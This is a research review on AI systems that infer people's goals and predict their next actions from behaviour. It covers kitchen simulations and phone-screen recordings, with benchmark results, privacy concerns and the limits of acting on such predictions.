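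The reward also encourages the model to find good alternatives. If it proposed washing up, whose prior and likelihood are both 0.1, instead of coffee, it could get at most −1.20. The formula assumes that the hypotheses are different. A model that listed tea twice, at 50% each, would get −0.54, which is better than any honest answer in the table.

During training, the model generates 32 answers for each recorded moment, and the training procedure makes those with above-average rewards more likely in future. Without a suitable prior, the model could also get high rewards by proposing goals that make almost any action likely. The hypothesis that Ana wants to use everything in the kitchen is one example, so it needs a very low prior.

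### Faster help, at lower cost

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero in two settings. In a grid world, a simulated person wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other. In VirtualHome, the person does chores such as setting the table or loading the dishwasher. The speed-up is the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus one.

| Model | Grid questions | Household questions | Grid speed-up | Household speed-up |
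|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 37.7% | 42.8% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Same model after MindZero training | 95.0% | 72.7% | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 17.7% |

The small models have about four billion parameters. On the household questions, which come from MMToM-QA, another small model scored 77.8% after training, below the 80.2% AutoToM achieved with Gemini 3 Flash. But MindZero used only 4.4 trillion arithmetic operations per question, while AutoToM with a large open model used 390 trillion and scored 67.5%. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so the table doesn't show how MindZero compares with the best models now.

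A speed-up of 19.1% would cut Ana's twelve minutes to about ten. In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't help at all because their guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper turned back and forth until the task was over. The comparison there wasn't quite even, though, because MindZero's instructions included the rule that the person always picks up the nearer object first, while the other models had to infer it.

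In tests of household help, the full method gave a speed-up of 19.1%. This fell to 17.0% without the prior, 10.3% with only one hypothesis at a time, and 5.2% without the entropy term. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on staying uncertain for long enough. The figures come from 16 test episodes, each repeated three times.

Twelve students then took the simulated person's place and used a computer interface to do four household tasks, which took between 47 and 114 steps without help. The trained model sped them up by an average of 19.7%, with a standard error of 6.3 points. Before training, the same model sped them up by 2.6% on average and slowed them down on two of the four tasks. Gemini 3 Flash sped them up by 23.4%. The difference between Gemini and MindZero wasn't statistically significant, but a study of twelve people could easily miss a real difference of that size. The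 trained model's speed-up is good evidence that training on simulated behaviour can produce a model that helps real people, at least when the experimenter has told them what to do.

### Behaviour as a short program

Someone who makes coffee routinely may not be weighing up goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a person's behaviour as a short computer program. Its system, ROTE, has a language model write many Python programs that could have produced the observed actions. One for Ana might be "boil water; take out the milk; if there is no tea, put the milk back and make coffee".

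ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, giving shorter ones more weight at the start. Each program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the small error rate ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others has 0.02. Compared with a program that predicted every step correctly, a program's odds are therefore divided by 45 after one wrong prediction and by about 2,000 after two.

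In a grid world, ten people acted out ten routines that the researchers had described to them, such as patrolling the edge or moving in an L shape. After watching 20 steps, ROTE predicted their next actions better than a network trained to imitate behaviour, a language model asked directly, or AutoToM. On average, it did about as well as 25 people given the same task. It did better than they did on some repetitive routines, but they were much better at anticipating purposeful ones, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

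When a simulated agent moved to a new map, the programs from the old map still predicted its actions better than the other methods did. Once ROTE has a program, predicting ten steps ahead takes little longer than predicting one, because ROTE only has to run the code.

The right amount of structure for the programs depended on who was being observed. Requiring a fixed set of modes, such as "searching" and "carrying", with rules for switching between them, worked well for the simulated agents. A looser version worked best for people. In a household simulator where language models controlled the agents, the strict version did significantly worse than letting ROTE write code with no required structure.

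ROTE predicts actions but doesn't infer goals. Even a program that predicted Ana's actions perfectly wouldn't show what would help her, just as the explanation that she wants nothing and simply acts as she does wouldn't. Predicting her actions may be enough for a robot that only needs to stay out of her way.

### Changing a belief to see what follows

Doering and colleagues don't use a language model. Their neural network must output estimates of a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs before it predicts a destination. An observer can then change one of those estimates and see how the prediction changes. In Ana's case, the observer could ask what she would do if she thought the coffee had run out.

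The network picked the right one of 24 destinations 36% of the time after seeing half of a simulated walk, and 56% after seeing all of it. A Bayesian method that used the simulator's own rules for generating routes was right 35% of the time at the halfway point and 93% at the end. Changing the network's input to indicate that a pedestrian wanted food instead of a class shifted its prediction towards places that sell food, and marking a destination as closed made the network less likely to predict it.

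The network's inferences about beliefs were much less reliable. Its F1 score for identifying the few places that a pedestrian wrongly thinks are closed was only 33%. (F1 combines the share of those places that the network finds with the share of its answers that are right, and 100% is perfect.) Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point. Accurate predictions of where someone will go therefore don't show that a system has inferred their beliefs correctly.

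The network also needs more than one episode. It compares ten of the pedestrian's other walks with five recent ones. If the pedestrian has stopped visiting a favourite café, the network can infer that they think it is closed. Ana's observer has only one morning and no record of which cupboard she normally opens.

### What the scores leave untested

In most of these tests, a program generated the behaviour from a known goal. MindZero's simulated person in the grid world takes a random action 15% of the time and otherwise follows the shortest path almost perfectly (β = 100). This simulated person makes slips but has no habits, false beliefs or half-finished plans. Even the students in the human study had assigned tasks, so they had no reason to change their minds partway through.

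MindZero's household instructions also narrow the possible goals by listing five kinds of task and the objects and places that a goal can include. Without such a list, a model may rely too much on the setting to guess the goal. In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed models simulated household scenes in which someone was looking for a missing object. A model might say that a person in a kitchen was going to clean the kitchenware, or that a person in a bedroom was going to make the bed. Nine trained people did clearly better than all the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that relies too much on the setting might say that Ana spent her four minutes at the cupboards tidying them.

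Finally, every likelihood contains an assumption about how people decide. A planner's assumption is visible because someone has to choose β, but a language model's is hidden in its answers to questions such as how likely a person who wants black coffee is to fetch milk. A language model may allow for mistakes that no one thought to put in a formula, because people write a great deal about forgetting things and acting out of habit. But the observer can't inspect the assumption or adjust it for Ana. The model's estimates can also be too extreme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose older language models for CLIPS because those models spread their probabilities more widely.

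MindZero's training can't correct a bad estimate from the larger model, because that estimate determines the reward. Suppose people who want black coffee but have Ana's old habit fetch the milk 60% of the time, but the larger model estimates 27%. With equal priors, the correct probability that Ana wants tea when she fetches the milk is 0.55. The small model would still earn its highest reward by outputting 0.73, and training it on more mornings would only make it produce that answer more reliably.

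## Predicting a person's next steps from screen activity

Phones and computers can record people for minutes or weeks doing what they would have done anyway, but the recordings don't capture what happens away from the screen.

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used such recordings to predict what people do next. Their data came from an earlier project that continuously captured adults' phone screens. They chose 20 people who used their phones for at least an hour every day and took four weeks of recordings from each, totalling 1.9 million screenshots and about 1,800 hours of screen time.

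### From screenshots to described actions

To turn the images into a trajectory, a program discards near-duplicates and sends the rest in groups of 60 to a language model that can read images. The model writes a short description of each action, such as clicking a folder in a sidebar. The phone recordings produced about 360,000 actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

These descriptions contain errors. Shaikh and colleagues tested the method on three ten-minute computer sessions, comparing its output with 354 descriptions that they had corrected by hand. The average similarity was 0.60 out of 1 when the model had only screenshots, and 0.70 when it also had the clicks and key presses. The phone recordings did not include touches or typing, so the accuracy of their descriptions may be closer to 0.60.

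Small or quick actions are easy to miss. In *The Invisible Mentor*, Yan, Head and colleagues (2025) built a system that looks at a spreadsheet user's screen every five seconds. In 25 recorded sessions of simple tasks, its F1 score for identifying what people had done was about 90%. But it missed 58% of the times people bolded text and 36% of the times they changed its colour.

The level of description also matters. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, label computer use at four levels, from single clicks and key presses up to goals such as exporting a spreadsheet. A blind person might press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted person clicks once, though both could be taking the same step towards a goal. The study's automatic labels agreed with manual ones for 77% to 87% of actions, depending on the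 kind of label. It also found that AI agents made fewer corrections and asked for help less often than people doing the same tasks, a difference that wouldn't appear in a list of goals. "Made coffee" describes Ana's morning accurately but leaves out the milk and the first cupboard, which are the best evidence of how she planned.

### Remembering, predicting and comparing

Shaikh and colleagues' system, LongNAP, sees a person's last 16 actions, about four minutes of phone use, and predicts the next eight, about two minutes. It works in four steps:

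1. Write a note about what the person seems to be doing.
2. Use the note to search earlier notes and observations about the same person.
3. Revise the note using whatever the search finds, and predict eight actions.
4. Compare the prediction with what the person did.

In one example, someone has just read the reviews of their research paper. LongNAP initially writes only that they may revise it. Its earlier notes record that this person puts off writing and uses the messaging app Slack to share out work, so it predicts that they will look at their experiments and then message their co-authors.

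Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the prediction with what the person does next and scores it from 0 to 1. Training then works much as it did for MindZero, but it rewards predictions that match the person's next actions instead of hypotheses that explain their past ones. LongNAP also saves its best note for later searches.

The researchers trained a separate model for each of the 20 people on their first two weeks of screen activity and tested it on their fourth. Two of the researchers also compared pairs of predictions with what the person had done and chose the better prediction in each pair.

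| Method | Average score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with similar past actions | 0.27 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, recent actions only | 0.26 | 55% |
| Same small model as LongNAP, trained to imitate | 0.21 | 30% |
| Same small model, untrained | 0.18 | 33% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from training on data from the person being predicted. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a single model on ten people and tested it on five others, it scored about 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Gemini. Some people were also much easier to predict than others. One used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, and Gemini scored 0.42 for them without any additional training.

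Shaikh and colleagues count a prediction as well aligned if it scores at least 0.5, which roughly means that the main actions match but some details or their order may not. By this standard, 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions were well aligned. They then had LongNAP make each prediction 20 times and used how closely the attempts agreed as a measure of confidence. Among the most confident predictions, 26% were well aligned.

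### How far to trust the scores

Gemini 3 Flash scored the predictions in both training and testing, so LongNAP may have partly learned to make predictions that this model scores highly. The human comparisons suggest that this doesn't explain its whole lead, but choosing the better of two predictions doesn't test whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold. Gemini models also wrote the descriptions of what people did, so a mistake in a description could make a correct prediction look wrong.

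*NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for using language models as judges. When people ranked predictions of single actions by how close they were to the actual action, four language models agreed with 88% to 91% of their preferences. The people agreed with each other 86% of the time.

Meng and colleagues also tested prediction away from the screen. One volunteer wore camera glasses for about 800 hours over 126 days. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, four large models scored 0.35 to 0.38 for the next action, compared with 0.21 for repeating the last action. The models scored 0.18 to 0.20 for the next ten actions. In a small test of 24 moments, the volunteer predicted their own behaviour about as well as the strongest models did. The low scores may therefore reflect how unpredictable people are as much as the models' limitations.

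Giving one model a longer history helped mostly up to 100 events, or about eight minutes at the finest level of description. This suggests that the last few minutes contain much of what a general-purpose model can use. The finding doesn't contradict LongNAP's results, because LongNAP trained on weeks of behaviour and searched it selectively.

### What the recordings expose

A month of screenshots can include private messages, bank details and health information. Shaikh and colleagues worked on secure servers with ethical approval, and they acknowledge that individuals would find such precautions very hard to take. They also worry that people will disclose more because recording is easy and the help is attractive. They suggest running the models on people's own devices, or removing private details before sending data elsewhere.

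In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) describe a desktop assistant whose screen-watching, learning and note storage run on a single consumer graphics card, so screenshots don't have to leave the user's machine. This limits what outside companies see, but somebody could still use such a system to spy on the user. Shao and colleagues therefore say that any use should require explicit consent, which people can withdraw.

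### Dividing phone use into intentions

LongNAP predicts actions without identifying their purpose. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) first divides a stream of phone actions into separate intentions, such as ordering a latte without ice, and then predicts the next intention. The real data come from 90 people who used a recording app that asked them, whenever they switched apps, to describe briefly what they were doing. This gave 13,149 intentions with about ten actions each. Language models and an automated phone user generated another 59,362, so more than four fifths of the dataset is synthetic, but all the test data are real.

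The system describes each action using the screenshots before and after it, groups the actions, and names the intention behind each group. It then predicts the next intention from up to 50 earlier ones, the time, and a written profile of the person's habits. The table shows how training changed the results for one small language model.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
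| Intentions correctly separated | 12% | 100% |
| Similarity of inferred intention to the stated one | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Category of next intention correct | 43.5% | 50% |
| Similarity of predicted next intention to the real one | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The perfect score for separating intentions is less impressive than it looks, because the recording app started a new intention whenever someone switched apps. The descriptions of the actions name the app, so a program could find the boundaries by looking for a new name. But someone with a single aim, such as arranging a dinner, may go back and forth between messages, a map and a calendar. In Ana's kitchen, the same rule would start a new intention at each cupboard, even if she was looking for the same jar throughout. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which several intentions overlap and some of the activity is irrelevant.

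Grouping the actions still helped. When the same small model predicted the next intention directly from the action descriptions, it chose the right category only 8.5% of the time, even after training. The model that chose categories best was right 54% of the time for people in the training data, but 44% of the time for ten others.

Yan, Ding and colleagues then had another program carry out the predicted intentions on a simulated phone. It completed the intended task 22.7% of the time at best, compared with 47.6% when they gave it the true intention, so wrong predictions caused many of the failures but not all.

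Researchers can check an inferred intention by asking people what they are doing. *GUIDE* (2026) uses people's spoken commentary for the same purpose, testing whether models can infer the same intentions from the screen alone. However, knowing that someone intends to order a latte doesn't tell us whether they would rather spend less on coffee.

### Suggesting a better way to work

The spreadsheet system, InvisibleMentor, makes suggestions after someone has finished a task instead of predicting what they will do next. A language model reconstructs their steps from the recording, looks for inefficient ones and offers up to three alternatives. In one example, someone tidied a column by replacing "W" with "Woman", and then had to replace "Womenomen". The system suggested a formula to tidy the column in one step.

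Twenty regular spreadsheet users each completed a data-analysis task and then compared InvisibleMentor's suggestions with those of Excel Copilot, which they had to ask for help in words. They rated InvisibleMentor's suggestions higher on all eight questions, including usefulness and clarity, and said that getting help from it took less effort. This is good evidence that people like not having to explain what they have just done. The study didn't measure whether participants worked faster afterwards.

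InvisibleMentor also has to assume that people mainly want to finish with fewer steps and fewer mistakes. Similarly, telling Ana to start with the second cupboard would help her only if she had wanted coffee all along. For spreadsheets the assumption is usually reasonable, though some people may prefer a slower method they can check. If it is wrong, they can ignore the suggestion.

### The snoozed alarm

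Shaikh and colleagues introduce next-action prediction with someone who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A good model might predict another snooze, after which the person turns off the alarm and opens their phone. Suppose this is exactly what happens. At least three explanations would have predicted the next snooze equally well:

| Explanation | What would help |
|---|---|
| They want to sleep late and forgot to turn off the alarm | Turn it off |
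| They want to get up but give in every morning | Make it harder to snooze |
| They like to wake slowly and set the alarm early to allow for it | Leave it alone |

Observing a month of snoozing would make the forecast more reliable, but it still wouldn't show that the person wants to sleep late, because behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases.

A system that stores conclusions about people could turn a forecast of someone's next step into a false conclusion about that person. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a program that turns screenshots into statements about a person's behaviour, beliefs and preferences, each with a confidence level. If the program recorded that someone who snoozed an alarm prefers to sleep late, further snoozes might raise that statement's confidence level, even though other explanations fit them equally well.

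Shaikh and colleagues recognise that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them do it. They have also released a simple assistant that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts. If LongNAP correctly predicted that the person with the alarm would press snooze, the assistant would press it for them.

### What an assistant should find out before acting

Other evidence could help to explain the snoozing. If the person sets the alarm for 7:00 again every evening, they probably haven't forgotten to turn it off. A calendar might show a meeting at 8:00, and messages apologising for being late would suggest that they regret staying in bed. None of this is conclusive, so the assistant should also ask the person, preferably in the evening. Someone who gives in to temptation may ask to be woken at 7:00 and then, at 7:02, ask to be left alone, so the assistant needs to know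 in advance which request to follow.

An assistant that can predict what someone wants to do must also predict whether they want help with it. Shao and colleagues' assistant learns this from the suggestions people accept or dismiss and from their requests for help. Ten people used it for a week. On the first day, six of them received no suggestion they found helpful. The assistant's F1 score for offering help when people wanted it rose from 0.20 to 0.52, but all ten used the version that adapts, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to the assistant.

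When one of the researchers used the assistant for a separate week, it learned to help when they filled in an unfinished part of a document and to stay silent when they read it through. But people can accept help with habits they would rather break, and Shao and colleagues warn that an assistant that keeps adapting may reinforce those habits.

The assistant also needs to know what it may do without asking. According to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people differ in when they welcome an interruption, which parts of their lives they want help with and how much control they want to keep, and they often prefer to confirm an action before the assistant takes it. The system by Yan, Ding and colleagues asks for this confirmation, but they haven't yet tested whether real users find its suggestions useful or well timed.

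An assistant that acted on LongNAP's most confident predictions would be right only 26% of the time, even if people always wanted help with whatever they were about to do. Acting without asking would be worthwhile only if the average correct action helped nearly three times as much as the average wrong one harmed. That might be true of opening an app a few seconds early, but probably not of sending a message or turning off an alarm before an important meeting.
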